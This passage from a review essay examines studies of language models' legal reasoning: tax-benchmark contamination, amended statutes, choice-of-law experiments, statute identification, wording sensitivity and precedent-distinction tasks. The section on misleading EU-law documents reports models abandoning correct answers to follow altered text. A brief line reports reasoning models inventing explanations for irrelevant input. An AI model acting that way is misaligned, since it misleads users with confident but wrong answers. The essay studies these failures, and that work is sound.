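Here p_o is the share of questions on which the model picks the genuine text, and p_e is how often it picked the same position in the first round, when the genuine text was absent. Suppose a model picked position C 10 per cent of the time in the first round and 70 per cent of the time once C held the genuine text. Then κ = (0.70 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or about 0.67. A κ of 0 means the model does no better than its own guessing, and a κ of 1 means it always picks the genuine text.

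Gemini 3 Pro scored between 90.5 and 92 per cent, depending on the position. The lowest scores for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o were 67, 47 and 24.5 per cent. These figures do not directly measure how much of SARA each model has memorised. One false version describes an amount as "equivalent to $0", where most people would write "equal to $0", and a model might choose the more natural sentence without having seen it before. Kordjamshidi and colleagues told Claude to avoid odd wording, but the correction for guessing cannot remove the effect of the odd wording that remains, because the first round contains no genuine text. Running the quiz on new cases, written in the same style after the models' training ended, would show how much of the score comes from style.

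Models with higher quiz scores also tended to do better on SARA's true-or-false claims. Across the nine models with both results, the correlation is about 0.7 using the lowest quiz scores, but it drops to about 0.3 without GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two least accurate models. Newer models are generally more capable and have had more time to encounter SARA, which would produce a correlation even if memory did not help.

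### Changing the tax rules

Kordjamshidi and colleagues therefore built SARA+, which contains new versions of the test. For some versions, they used GPT-5.2 to change numbers in the statute, in both the English text and the Prolog program, and checked the new rules by hand. For others, they changed amounts in the cases by up to 30 per cent, with or without changing the statute. The Prolog program then calculated the new answers. The researchers instructed the models to treat the statute provided as controlling even if it differed from what they had learned.

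Each model took the test in two ways. In the direct condition, it read the statute and the case and gave an answer. In the solver condition, it only translated the case into Prolog facts, and the program applied the human-coded statute to them. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 100 true-or-false claims that involve numbers and on the questions that ask for the exact tax.

| Model and task | Original | Cases changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
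|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, claims | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-5 with solver, claims | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| GPT-5, exact tax | 80 | 76 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-5 with solver, exact tax | 83 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, claims | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, exact tax | 81 | 74 | 75 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4, claims | 95 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4, exact tax | 49 | 51 | 30 | 34 |
| GPT-4.1, claims | 80 | 82 | 81 | 84 |
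| GPT-4.1, exact tax | 42 | 38 | 49 | 32 |

The researchers also paraphrased the 172 claims that need no calculation, which had little effect. GPT-5 stayed at 90 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 92 to 89 and GPT-5.2 rose from 86 to 92. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that the models handle new wording well but reason unreliably about new cases and rules, and that contamination had substantially inflated the models' original scores.

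### Why the scores fell

The scores on true-or-false claims are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they first appear. Nine of the twelve models scored at least 95 per cent on the original claims, but those nine scored between 83 and 86 per cent when only the cases changed, and between 83 and 85 when only the rules changed. If the models had earned the lost points through memory, those with the highest quiz scores should have lost the most. But Gemini 3 Pro lost 13 and 15 points, and GPT-5.1, whose lowest quiz score was about half as high, lost 12 and 13. These similar losses suggest that the new tests share a set of questions that are too hard for nearly every strong model, or that have wrong answers in the key.

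A model that had memorized every old answer could also get a typical score on the test with changed rules, because that test reuses the old claims. If about one answer in seven had flipped, repeating all the old answers would score about 84 per cent. Kordjamshidi and colleagues do not report how many flipped. But such a model would fail almost completely when asked for the exact tax on a changed income, since the amount it remembered would be wrong. GPT-5's score fell only from 80 to 76 when the incomes were changed.

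The exact-tax questions are the better test of memory for this reason, and scores on them fell only modestly. The twelve models averaged 58 per cent on the original questions, 56 with changed rules, 53 with changed cases and 50 with both. Each test has only about a hundred questions, so a shift of a few points for a single model may be chance. The clearest exception to the modest falls is Claude Opus 4. Its score held steady when the cases changed but fell from 49 to 30 per cent when the rules changed, as one would expect if it partly calculated with remembered rates.

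The claims may have become harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In the tests with changed cases, the researchers made false claims by moving the correct tax up or down by about 1 to 5 per cent. If the true tax was $5,527, for example, the false figure might be $5,685, the result of using 30 per cent instead of 28. A rough estimate cannot distinguish the two. They used the same method in the test where both rules and cases changed but, according to Kordjamshidi and colleagues' description, not in the test where only the rules changed.

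On the test with both changes, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had the five lowest scores on claims, from 70 to 75 per cent, but were at or near the top when asked for the exact tax. GPT-4.1 judged 84 per cent of the claims correctly but calculated only 32 per cent of the taxes correctly. It is hard to see why models that calculate tax more accurately would be worse at judging claims about amounts, unless something is wrong with the claims or their official answers. If a claim labelled true gave a slightly wrong amount, an accurate model would reject it and be marked wrong, while a less accurate model might accept it.

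The solver's steady 95 per cent does not rule out such errors, because the official answers come from the same Prolog rules that the solver uses. If the English statute and the program disagreed somewhere, a model that read the English correctly would be marked wrong and the solver would be marked right. This could explain falls in scores only where the rules changed, since the program and the English text of the original statute had already agreed on the original cases. A tax lawyer could settle much of the matter by using the English text to decide the claims that all the strong models got "wrong".

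### What the solver contributes

The model also has less to do in the solver condition, because people had already read the statute and turned it into code. It only had to understand the case. GPT-4o calculated 10 per cent of the original taxes correctly by itself and 82 per cent with the solver. It must therefore have understood most of the cases, and its mistakes without the solver must have come from either reading the statute or doing the calculation. Distinguishing between these would require a third condition, in which the model read the English statute but could use a calculator.

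The direct method did better on claims that need no calculation. GPT-5 judged 90 per cent of them correctly by itself and 81 per cent with the solver. These claims are often about family relationships, residence and employment. A single fact entered the wrong way round, such as a parent recorded as the child, is enough to make the program return the wrong answer.

A solver can also reduce errors by declining to answer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested systems that give no answer when the generated program fails a check. In the figures that Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 answered directly and got 76 per cent of the taxes right and 24 per cent wrong. With human-written rules and the check, it got 50 per cent right and 2 per cent wrong, and left the rest unanswered. The second system may well be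 better for a taxpayer who can take the unanswered cases to an accountant.

### Amended statutes

Several recent tests use real amendments to laws or imitate them. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well five systems, including language models, predict court judgments under 31 types of revision, such as extending a law to more people, removing a condition or changing the length of a sentence. Courts have not yet decided cases under many of these revisions, so the researchers worked out from each revision whether the outcome should change or stay the same.

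Han and colleagues found that the systems were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but weak when it should change. A system that ignored every amendment would show the same pattern. The language models adapted better only when the revision changed the sentence. All the systems also did better when a change was explicit than when the researchers reworded it to be implicit, which suggests to Han and colleagues that the systems may rely on keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a test of Taiwanese law, describes the fault as falling back on outdated legal concepts from the training data.

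A smaller study of Indian contract law found a similar weakness. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on contract formation, but only seven of ten on remedies and a 2018 amendment to them. Perplexity's Sonar got six of the ten and Meta AI five. The study suggests that the models rely too heavily on older precedents, but acknowledges that it cannot establish the cause. The ten questions may also have been harder.

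Models can also make the opposite mistake and apply new law where the old law governs. Courts usually decide a dispute under the law in force when the relevant events happened. If someone guaranteed a loan in 2016 and the dispute reached a Chinese court in 2023, the judge might have to apply the law that preceded the Civil Code of 2021. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a test for this mistake from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. They gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and asked which provisions applied and in which version.

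The score divides the number of correct pairs of provision and version by the number of provisions that either the court or the model selected. If the court applied two old provisions, and the model named both but gave the new version of one, the model would score one half. All nine models scored above 70 per cent when the new law governed and below 25 per cent when the old law did. For each model, between 69 and 94 per cent of errors, weighted by case, came from applying the Civil Code instead of an earlier statute.

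Ignorance of the law explains little of this. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the models correctly identified whether a provision came from the Civil Code or the older statute 88 to 100 per cent of the time. They also scored above 80 per cent on questions about when each version applies. Longer reasoning did not consistently help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 3 per cent on old-law cases at every reasoning setting, while GPT-5.4 rose from 2 per cent without reasoning to 24 per cent at high effort.

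A hint about the timing of laws helped more. With a weak hint, GPT-5.4 at high effort reached 42 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 50, up from around 14. The models therefore contained relevant information that they did not use until the prompt hinted at it. They may have treated the question as one about current law, which is what people asking a chatbot about the law usually mean. In these cases that reading was wrong, and the dates in the facts were often not enough to correct it.

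Amendments can also make a benchmark's official answers out of date. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their official answers. Only nine record which version of the statute an answer relies on, and none grades a model on the version. When a legislature amends one of those statutes, the benchmark may mark a model wrong for correctly applying the new text but will still give credit for a memorised old answer.

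### A parallel from chess

Chess allows a cleaner version of the experiment because a program can evaluate every move. In atomic chess, a capture sets off an explosion that also removes neighbouring pieces, so a move that wins in ordinary chess can be disastrous. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti (2026) chose 200 positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 play each position under both sets of rules, and measured how much the chosen move reduced the player's chance of winning.

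The average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic chess rules. More reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models' play got much worse when the researchers removed the rules from the prompt, so the models were making some use of the new rules. The gap did not appear in positions that had not been selected for a conflict between the two games, which counts against the idea that atomic chess is simply harder.

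Co and Konuganti also read the models' written reasoning and found a recurring error, in which a model correctly worked out that a capture was disastrous under atomic rules and then played it.

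## Experiments that change the facts or the wording

Researchers can also keep the rule the same and change the case, as most of the variations on the bridge example do. The strongest evidence that a language model can pass both sensitivity and invariance tests in law comes from an experiment that began with human judges.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In 2024, the legal scholars Klerman and Spamann reported how 61 US federal judges had decided an invented case. Beatrice Parker was severely injured in a car accident while her friend Gary Rodgers was driving. A court had set her damages for pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the full sum under Nebraska law, but Kansas law, as described in the materials, capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. They worked from findings of fact, a memorandum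 from each side and the full text of the legal sources cited in the memoranda.

Klerman and Spamann varied three things, with two options for each, which made 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the case:

- The court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both friends lived.
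- The accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round.
- Either Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic character. One might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer, for example.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials 25 times for each version. GPT-5 chose the legally prescribed law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of judges who chose the prescribed law in each version, calculated from the gaps Posner and Saran report between the judges and GPT-5.

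| Court | Accident | Both lived in | Prescribed law | Judges, plaintiff sympathetic | Judges, defendant sympathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 33 | 100 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 100 | 75 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 54 | 75 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 18 | 33 |

The design is a good test because no single fact is enough to find the answer. Kansas law is correct only for South Dakota with an accident in Nebraska, or Wyoming with an accident in Kansas. A model would be right in four of the eight versions if it always chose Kansas law, the law of the place of the accident, or the law of the friends' home state, or if it always helped the more sympathetic party.

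GPT-4.1's results illustrate such a shortcut. The model followed the law in every South Dakota run and in no Wyoming run, so it chose the friends' home state every time and scored 50 per cent overall. Llama 4 Scout also scored 50 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick 75, o4-mini 79, GPT-4o 90 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100 per cent.

The versions that differ only in who is sympathetic test invariance, and none of the eight models showed a statistically significant effect of sympathy. Posner and Saran also told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and drew its attention to sympathy directly, but it still followed the law every time.

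Posner and Saran's earlier experiment, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), had a similar result. They gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal and varied the relevant precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the original study. The 31 federal judges who had decided the same appeal gave less weight to precedent and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant.

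### Were the judges wrong?

Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures from the prescribed law in the car accident case were errors. Under South Dakota's test, a court considers where the injury and the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The state's precedents favour the law of the friends' shared home state, but Posner and Saran think the test leaves room for another answer. One judge who chose Kansas law noted that the friends had rented the car in Kansas, that the accident had happened there and that Parker was treated there.

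Some judges may also have thought the cap unjust. Only 31 per cent of all the judges applied it, although the law prescribed it for 46 per cent. The gap was about twice as large in South Dakota as in Wyoming, as one would expect if a flexible test made it easier to avoid a result that seemed unfair. Each version had only about eight judges on average, so the individual percentages in the table are unreliable.

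If the South Dakota test leaves judges a choice, GPT-5's perfect score there shows only that it agreed with Klerman and Spamann's reading. Treating a flexible test as a fixed rule might even be a fault in a judge. The Wyoming half measures rule application better, because Wyoming's rule prescribes one answer.

### What one well-known doctrine can show

GPT-5 meets the working definition of applying the rule across these eight versions, but they cover a narrow range. The 200 runs are repeated attempts at one case, so they measure how reliably GPT-5 reaches the same result, not how many different legal problems it can solve. Posner and Saran agree that the runs are more like asking one person many times than asking 200 people.

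A model may also have learned from American cases and textbooks that Wyoming applies the law of the place of the accident and South Dakota usually applies the law of a shared home state. The materials contained the same doctrines, along with each side's argument for its preferred answer, so a model could get the right result from memory, from the materials or from both. Swapping the two states' doctrines in the materials would distinguish these explanations, because a model that relied on memory would get every version wrong.

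Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 had memorised the experiment. It couldn't identify the study from the materials and sometimes attributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They also gave GPT-5 the materials and asked it about the Kansas cap. The Kansas Supreme Court had struck down the cap in 2019, after the judges took part in the experiment, but GPT-5 answered that Kansas had one, as the materials stated. These checks make it unlikely that GPT-5 simply remembered the answers, but they do not test its memory of the two doctrines.

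### Criminal cases with one fact changed

Chen and colleagues tried a wider range of changes. They built 8,000 pairs of short criminal cases under Chinese law and listed the applicable statutes for each case. In one bribery case, the altered version adds that the suspect surrendered voluntarily, so Article 67, which can reduce the punishment, now applies.

When a change to the facts should have altered which statutes applied, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right set 69 per cent of the time. Telling it to work through the legal conditions raised this to 71 per cent, and giving it worked examples raised it to 74 per cent. The researchers' own system, LexGuard, reached 77 per cent. It uses one copy of GPT-5.2 to argue for the prosecution and another for the defence, then a symbolic solver to check which statutes fit the facts they extract.

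On the statutes that define particular offences, LexGuard scored 81 per cent when the suspect's conduct changed, but only 51 per cent when the suspect's mental state or role changed. The second group had only 24 cases, so the difference is uncertain. It is plausible, though, because a story usually describes what someone did, while a reader often has to infer what they intended.

Chen and colleagues also tested groups of similar offences, such as theft and fraud, or robbery and extortion. Surface matching should make a model choose the wrong offence within a group, because the facts of a fraud can sound much like those of a theft. GPT-5.2 did this in only 6 per cent of the cases where at least one statute in the group applied, but it left out an applicable statute in 39 per cent. Most of its errors therefore do not look like confusion between similar offences. Surface matching could also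 cause omissions, however, when the facts don't resemble the usual example of a crime.

LexGuard cut omissions to 10 per cent and wrong choices to 2 per cent. However, LexGuard and GPT-5.2 may not have been tested on the same questions, because LexGuard's percentages are consistent with a sample of 62 cases and GPT-5.2's with a sample of 391.

The results look much worse for changes that should make no difference. Chen and colleagues added misleading text to real criminal cases without altering the facts or the law. GPT-5.2 gave the same set of statutes with and without the added text in only 6 per cent of cases, and LexGuard did so in 26 per cent.

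These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the misleading text. The real cases involve about five statutes each, and adding or dropping one counts as a change. If a model had an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its answer on each of five statutes, it would keep the whole set only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). Some changes would happen even if the model received the same text twice.

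The systems also gave very few correct answers that the misleading text could spoil. In one group of 38 cases, LexGuard answered four correctly before the text was added and two afterwards, which appears in the results as a 50 per cent success rate for the misleading text. GPT-5.2 was right both before and after in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The experiment strongly suggests that both systems struggle to list every applicable statute, but it provides only weak evidence about what distracts them.

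### Misleading documents

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) studied how misleading information in the documents a model consults affects its answers. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered without documents, with the genuine documents, and with versions altered to suggest a wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test with medical exam questions and background passages. The table shows percentage accuracy for five of the seven models.

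| Model | EU law, no documents | EU law, genuine | EU law, altered | Medicine, no documents | Medicine, genuine | Medicine, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
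| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on authoritative-looking text, that the problem is worse in law than in medicine, and that larger models are more easily misled. The first conclusion is well supported. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many of the legal questions correctly without any documents, but abandoned the correct answer when the altered documents supported a different one.

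The contrast with medicine is less certain. Five of the seven models also fell below 20 per cent accuracy on the medical questions, and only the two GPT-OSS models did much better in medicine than in law. The tests also differ in design. The researchers wrote the legal questions from the documents, so a model would naturally depend on those documents more than it would on background reading for a medical exam.

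These errors do not show surface matching either. The questions have four options, so a model that ignored the altered documents and guessed would score 25 per cent. Most models scored well below that in law, which suggests that they understood the documents and drew the conclusions those documents supported. Llama 3.1 8B gained least from the genuine legal documents and lost least from the altered ones, as one would expect of a model that is worse at understanding text. Following an altered text counted as a success in the tax experiments but is a failure here. In both cases, the models may be applying rules but doing little to check their source.

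Molfetta and colleagues also changed the answer format on public multiple-choice tests. Four of the changes, including relabelling the options and always putting the correct one last, moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's and GPT-OSS 120B's average scores in law by no more than about six points. But replacing the correct option with a statement that none of the options was correct lowered Gemini's score in law from 87 to 52 per cent and GPT-OSS 120B's from 78 to 46. In medicine, Gemini's score fell from 92 to 63 per cent and GPT-OSS 120B's from 90 to 71.

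With the question hidden, Gemini scored 65 per cent in law and GPT-OSS 120B scored 60. Both did better than when the question was visible but the correct option was missing. In medicine the order was reversed. Molfetta and colleagues take this as evidence that clues in the options inflate legal scores. This is plausible, but some of the score may reflect knowledge of the law, as in the Ukrainian judges' exam. Law exams also often ask for the best answer. When that option is removed, the next best may still be arguable, so choosing it is less clearly a mistake than choosing the wrong bone in an anatomy question.

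### A method from school mathematics

The studies described so far change what a case or its documents contain. Others are designed to keep the problem the same and change only its surface details, an approach that became well known through work on school mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 word problems from a public test into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers suggested that the models were not reasoning logically.

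Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of those models, leaving out OpenAI's. They objected that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, because a template that is hard for a model is usually hard in every version. They therefore estimated

log-odds of a correct answer = a + bV + uₜ

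where V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and uₜ is the difficulty of template t. The coefficient b measures the effect of the new version, and it was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models.

The new versions also contained larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured their size by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. Changing 8 and 30 to 80 and 300, for instance, raises the total from about 2.4 to 4.4. Once they took this total into account, about half of the significant effects disappeared. For five of the eight models, the effect was also no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, some of which let the model write a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

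An effect that is not statistically significant may still be real, since a test with 100 templates can easily miss a small one. Długosz and colleagues also did not retest the versions of *GSM-Symbolic* that added irrelevant clauses. But their results show that accuracy can fall after a change of names and numbers because the arithmetic is harder. This could also happen when researchers change the sums of money in a legal case.

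### Typos and irrelevant detail

Legal test questions are usually clear and well organised, but people who need legal help often cannot write that way. In about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year, at least one side has no lawyer. Surveys of federal courts have found that people without lawyers often leave out important facts or include them only deep in a long story. Lou and Shin (2026) argue in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that existing legal tests therefore measure how well a model does under the best conditions.

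They illustrated the point with 100 English questions from LEXam, the collection of Swiss law exams, and three small models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In one experiment, they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. In another, they added 10 or 30 sentences of scenic description on each side of the question, or scattered such sentences through it.

Accuracy generally fell, and the models' ranking sometimes changed. Lou and Shin call the experiment a primer and draw no firm conclusions from it. With 100 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about five points, so chance alone could reverse the ranking of two models with similar accuracy. Larger and newer models might also lose less accuracy.

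The typos can also change a question's meaning. In one sample question, the model must select the statements that "do not apply", which becomes "do nt apply" in the distorted version. A model that missed the damaged "not" would choose the opposite set of statements even if it knew the law. The scenic sentences don't change the question's meaning, so they test distraction more cleanly, but the test is easy. A real litigant is more likely to add details that sound legally relevant but aren't, such as a landlord's rudeness in a dispute about a deposit.

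### Ordinary meaning

American courts often interpret a word in a contract or statute as an ordinary speaker would understand it. In one case, a court had to decide whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what "landscaping" meant and argued that their vast training data could make them useful guides to everyday usage.

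*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by asking 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios, phrasing the question about each in nine ways. One form asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", and another reversed the order to "no or yes". Others asked whether he was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or which of two options was right. The model changed its judgment at least once across the nine forms in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

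The models varied in stability, which that headline figure doesn't show. GPT-4 gave the same judgment in at least seven of the nine forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, because Purushothama and colleagues wanted to test the claim that a large amount of training data is enough.

Some of the questions are hard for people too. One asks whether the reader disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. Four of the nine question forms produced 67 per cent of the minority judgments, and three of those four involved disagreement or a negative statement. Without those four forms, models were unanimous in a third of the combinations.

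A model can also look unstable because its answers depend too little on the wording. Three of the models gave the same judgment in all 138 scenarios when they answered the basic yes-or-no question. If one of them always answered "yes", it would judge John covered when asked if he is covered, and not covered when asked if he is not covered. Its judgment would change because its answer did not take the word "not" into account.

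The study also compared the models with people, since there is no official answer to what an ordinary speaker would think. An average of 30 people had judged each scenario, and GPT-4 came closest to their judgments. With the best cut-off for turning its probabilities into yes or no, it would have matched the majority 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered".

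One of GPT-4's errors involved Belinda, a sculptor whose policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". She had filled her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked and leaked. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people did. The case closely resembles a burst pipe, except that the liquid is not water. Surface matching would be expected to produce this error, but a single example can't establish that it did.

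Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. Paraphrasing had little effect on recent models in the tax cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that in a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was also relatively robust to changes in wording, but it still did not match people's judgments of ordinary meaning well.

Models can also respond to the same facts as people do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an experiment on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. Changing what other people normally do affected the models' judgments more than changing what was economically efficient, as it had with human participants. According to the study, a model that had merely memorised legal rules would show the opposite pattern. That is a fair argument that the models were not just reciting rules, but they might still have learned a simple association between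 unusual behaviour and blame.

### Other reasons why wording changes answers

Random variation may explain why a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, although such changes are often taken as a sign of surface matching. Posner and Saran cite work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some models gave inconsistent answers to exactly the same legal question in up to half of cases. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question wrongly, independently on each attempt. Two attempts at the same question will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time, so 18 per cent of answers would change after a paraphrase even if the new wording had no effect.

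A model may also answer wrongly because it misreads the facts. Suppose the bridge question described "an ambulance driving back after taking its patient to hospital". If the model misread this as meaning that the patient was still on board, it would answer that the ambulance may cross, applying the rule correctly to the wrong facts. Asking who is in the ambulance, without mentioning the rule, would help to reveal the mistake.

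A model may also understand every sentence but give weight to the wrong ones. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a test of models that use software tools, found that in most settings, models with extended reasoning were less robust to irrelevant or faulty information than models without extended reasoning. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise and sometimes invented explanations that made it seem sensible. The tasks were not legal, but a lawyer's question can contain just as much irrelevant material.

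A researcher could separate general distraction from surface matching by adding two passages of equal length to the bridge question, one at a time. One would describe the river, and the other an emergency that the same ambulance had attended the week before. If both passages caused the same number of errors, the extra length would be the likely cause. If only the emergency passage led the model to let the empty ambulance cross, surface matching would be a better explanation, because that passage has the right theme but no bearing on the rule.

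Finally, the new wording may mean something different. "Carrying a patient" and "carrying a sick person" are close in meaning but can cover different people. A healthy woman on her way to a routine scan is arguably a patient but not a sick person, while a man with a cold who gets a lift home from the ambulance crew is arguably a sick person but not a patient. A model that gave different answers for the two wordings might be responding to a real difference that the researcher missed.

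## Tasks split into stages

A wrong answer to a changed case does not show which step went wrong. A model that lets the empty ambulance cross the bridge may have misread the facts, overlooked the exception, or understood both and drawn the wrong conclusion. Researchers can separate these possibilities with a staged task, which divides a problem into steps and scores each one. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) presents such a task for arguments from precedent. The models found every difference between two cases, but most failed when they also had to work out which differences mattered.

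### Distinguishing a precedent

A lawyer whose opponent relies on an earlier case often tries to distinguish it, which means showing that it differs from the current case in a way that justifies a different outcome. Zhang and colleagues formalised this for American trade secret law, using a scheme from CATO, a 1990s teaching program.

A factor is a typical fact that favours one side. For example, the plaintiff's case is stronger if the defendant knew that the information was confidential, and weaker if the plaintiff took no security measures. The scheme has 26 factors, 13 for each side.

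In one example, Company A sues a former employee for stealing trade secrets. The employee knew the information was confidential, but Company A had no security measures and had waived confidentiality. In the precedent, Company B also had no security measures and lost to its former employee.

A distinction is a difference that makes the precedent a worse guide to the current case. It is either a factor that favoured the precedent's winner and is missing from the current case, or a factor that favours the precedent's loser and appears only in the current case. The employee's knowledge is a distinction because it favours the plaintiff and Company B had nothing like it. The waiver also appears only in the current case, but it is not a distinction because it favours the defendant, and the defendant won the earlier case even without it.

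Whether a distinction matters depends on what it helps to prove. In the scheme, factors support broader concerns, which support legal issues. For example, the employee's knowledge supports the concern that the employee had notice of confidentiality, which supports the issue of whether there was a confidential relationship. Each link is either strong or weak, and one weak link makes the whole path weak.

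One factor blocks an opposing factor in the same case when it has a strong path to a concern and the opposing factor has only a weak one. Suppose a company locked its premises but also waived confidentiality. The locks are strong evidence that it tried to keep its information secret, and the waiver is only weak evidence that it did not, so the locks block the waiver. Support is effective if it is strong, or if it is weak and nothing blocks it.

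A lawyer can emphasise a distinction by pointing to a concern or issue that the distinction supports and that nothing on the same side effectively supports in the other case. The opponent can downplay the distinction by pointing to a concern or issue that a different factor effectively supports in the other case. A distinction is significant if the lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent cannot downplay it.

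Company B had no factors in its favour, so the knowledge of Company A's employee is a significant distinction. If Company B's employee had signed a nondisclosure agreement, the defence could reply that Company B also had evidence of a confidential relationship and lost anyway, and the distinction would no longer be significant. One such substitute anywhere in the hierarchy is enough to downplay a distinction, so a model can get the answer wrong by overlooking a single path.

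### Scores on the three tasks

Zhang and colleagues generated 253 problems for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case. The first task was to list all the distinctions between two cases. The second was to judge the role of one given distinction in the argument. The third combined these and was to list all the significant distinctions. The prompts contained the definitions, a procedure, a worked example and, where the task required it, the hierarchy. A symbolic solver calculated the correct answers, and a model's list had to match the solver's exactly.

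The table shows percentage accuracy. The last column is a prediction from the scores on single distinctions, explained below.

| Model | Finding distinctions | Judging one distinction | Combined task | Combined task, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 92.09 | 23.32 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 85.77 | 21.74 | 54 |
| Qwen3, thinking | 100 | 78.66 | 33.99 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100 | 77.08 | 22.53 | 35 |
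| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 64.82 | 11.46 | 18 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 100 | 30.04 | 0.00 | 1 |

The two versions of Qwen3 have the same size and design, but only one is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. That version did much better on both of the harder tasks. The other version scored 30 per cent on single distinctions, which would be worse than a coin toss if the model only had to say whether the distinction was significant, as in the published prompt. The main text describes a stricter test, in which the model must say separately whether a lawyer can emphasise the distinction and whether the opponent can downplay it.

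### Did performance collapse?

Zhang and colleagues call the results of the combined task a collapse. Some drop is inevitable, though, because the task requires several correct judgments and gives no credit for a partly correct list. If a pair of cases has n distinctions and a model judges each correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a perfect list is pⁿ.

The one problem that Zhang and colleagues discuss in detail has four distinctions. With n = 4, the thinking version of Qwen3 is predicted to score 0.7866⁴, or about 38 per cent, and it scored 34 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash is predicted to score 18 per cent, and it scored 11 per cent. Compounding errors could explain most of the fall in these two models' scores.

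The calculation assumes that four distinctions are typical, that the models find all of them, that each is as easy to judge as in the single-distinction task, and that errors are independent. Four is a reasonable guess because drawing each case's factors at random would give about 3.4 distinctions per pair, although the researchers tailored the cases to each task.

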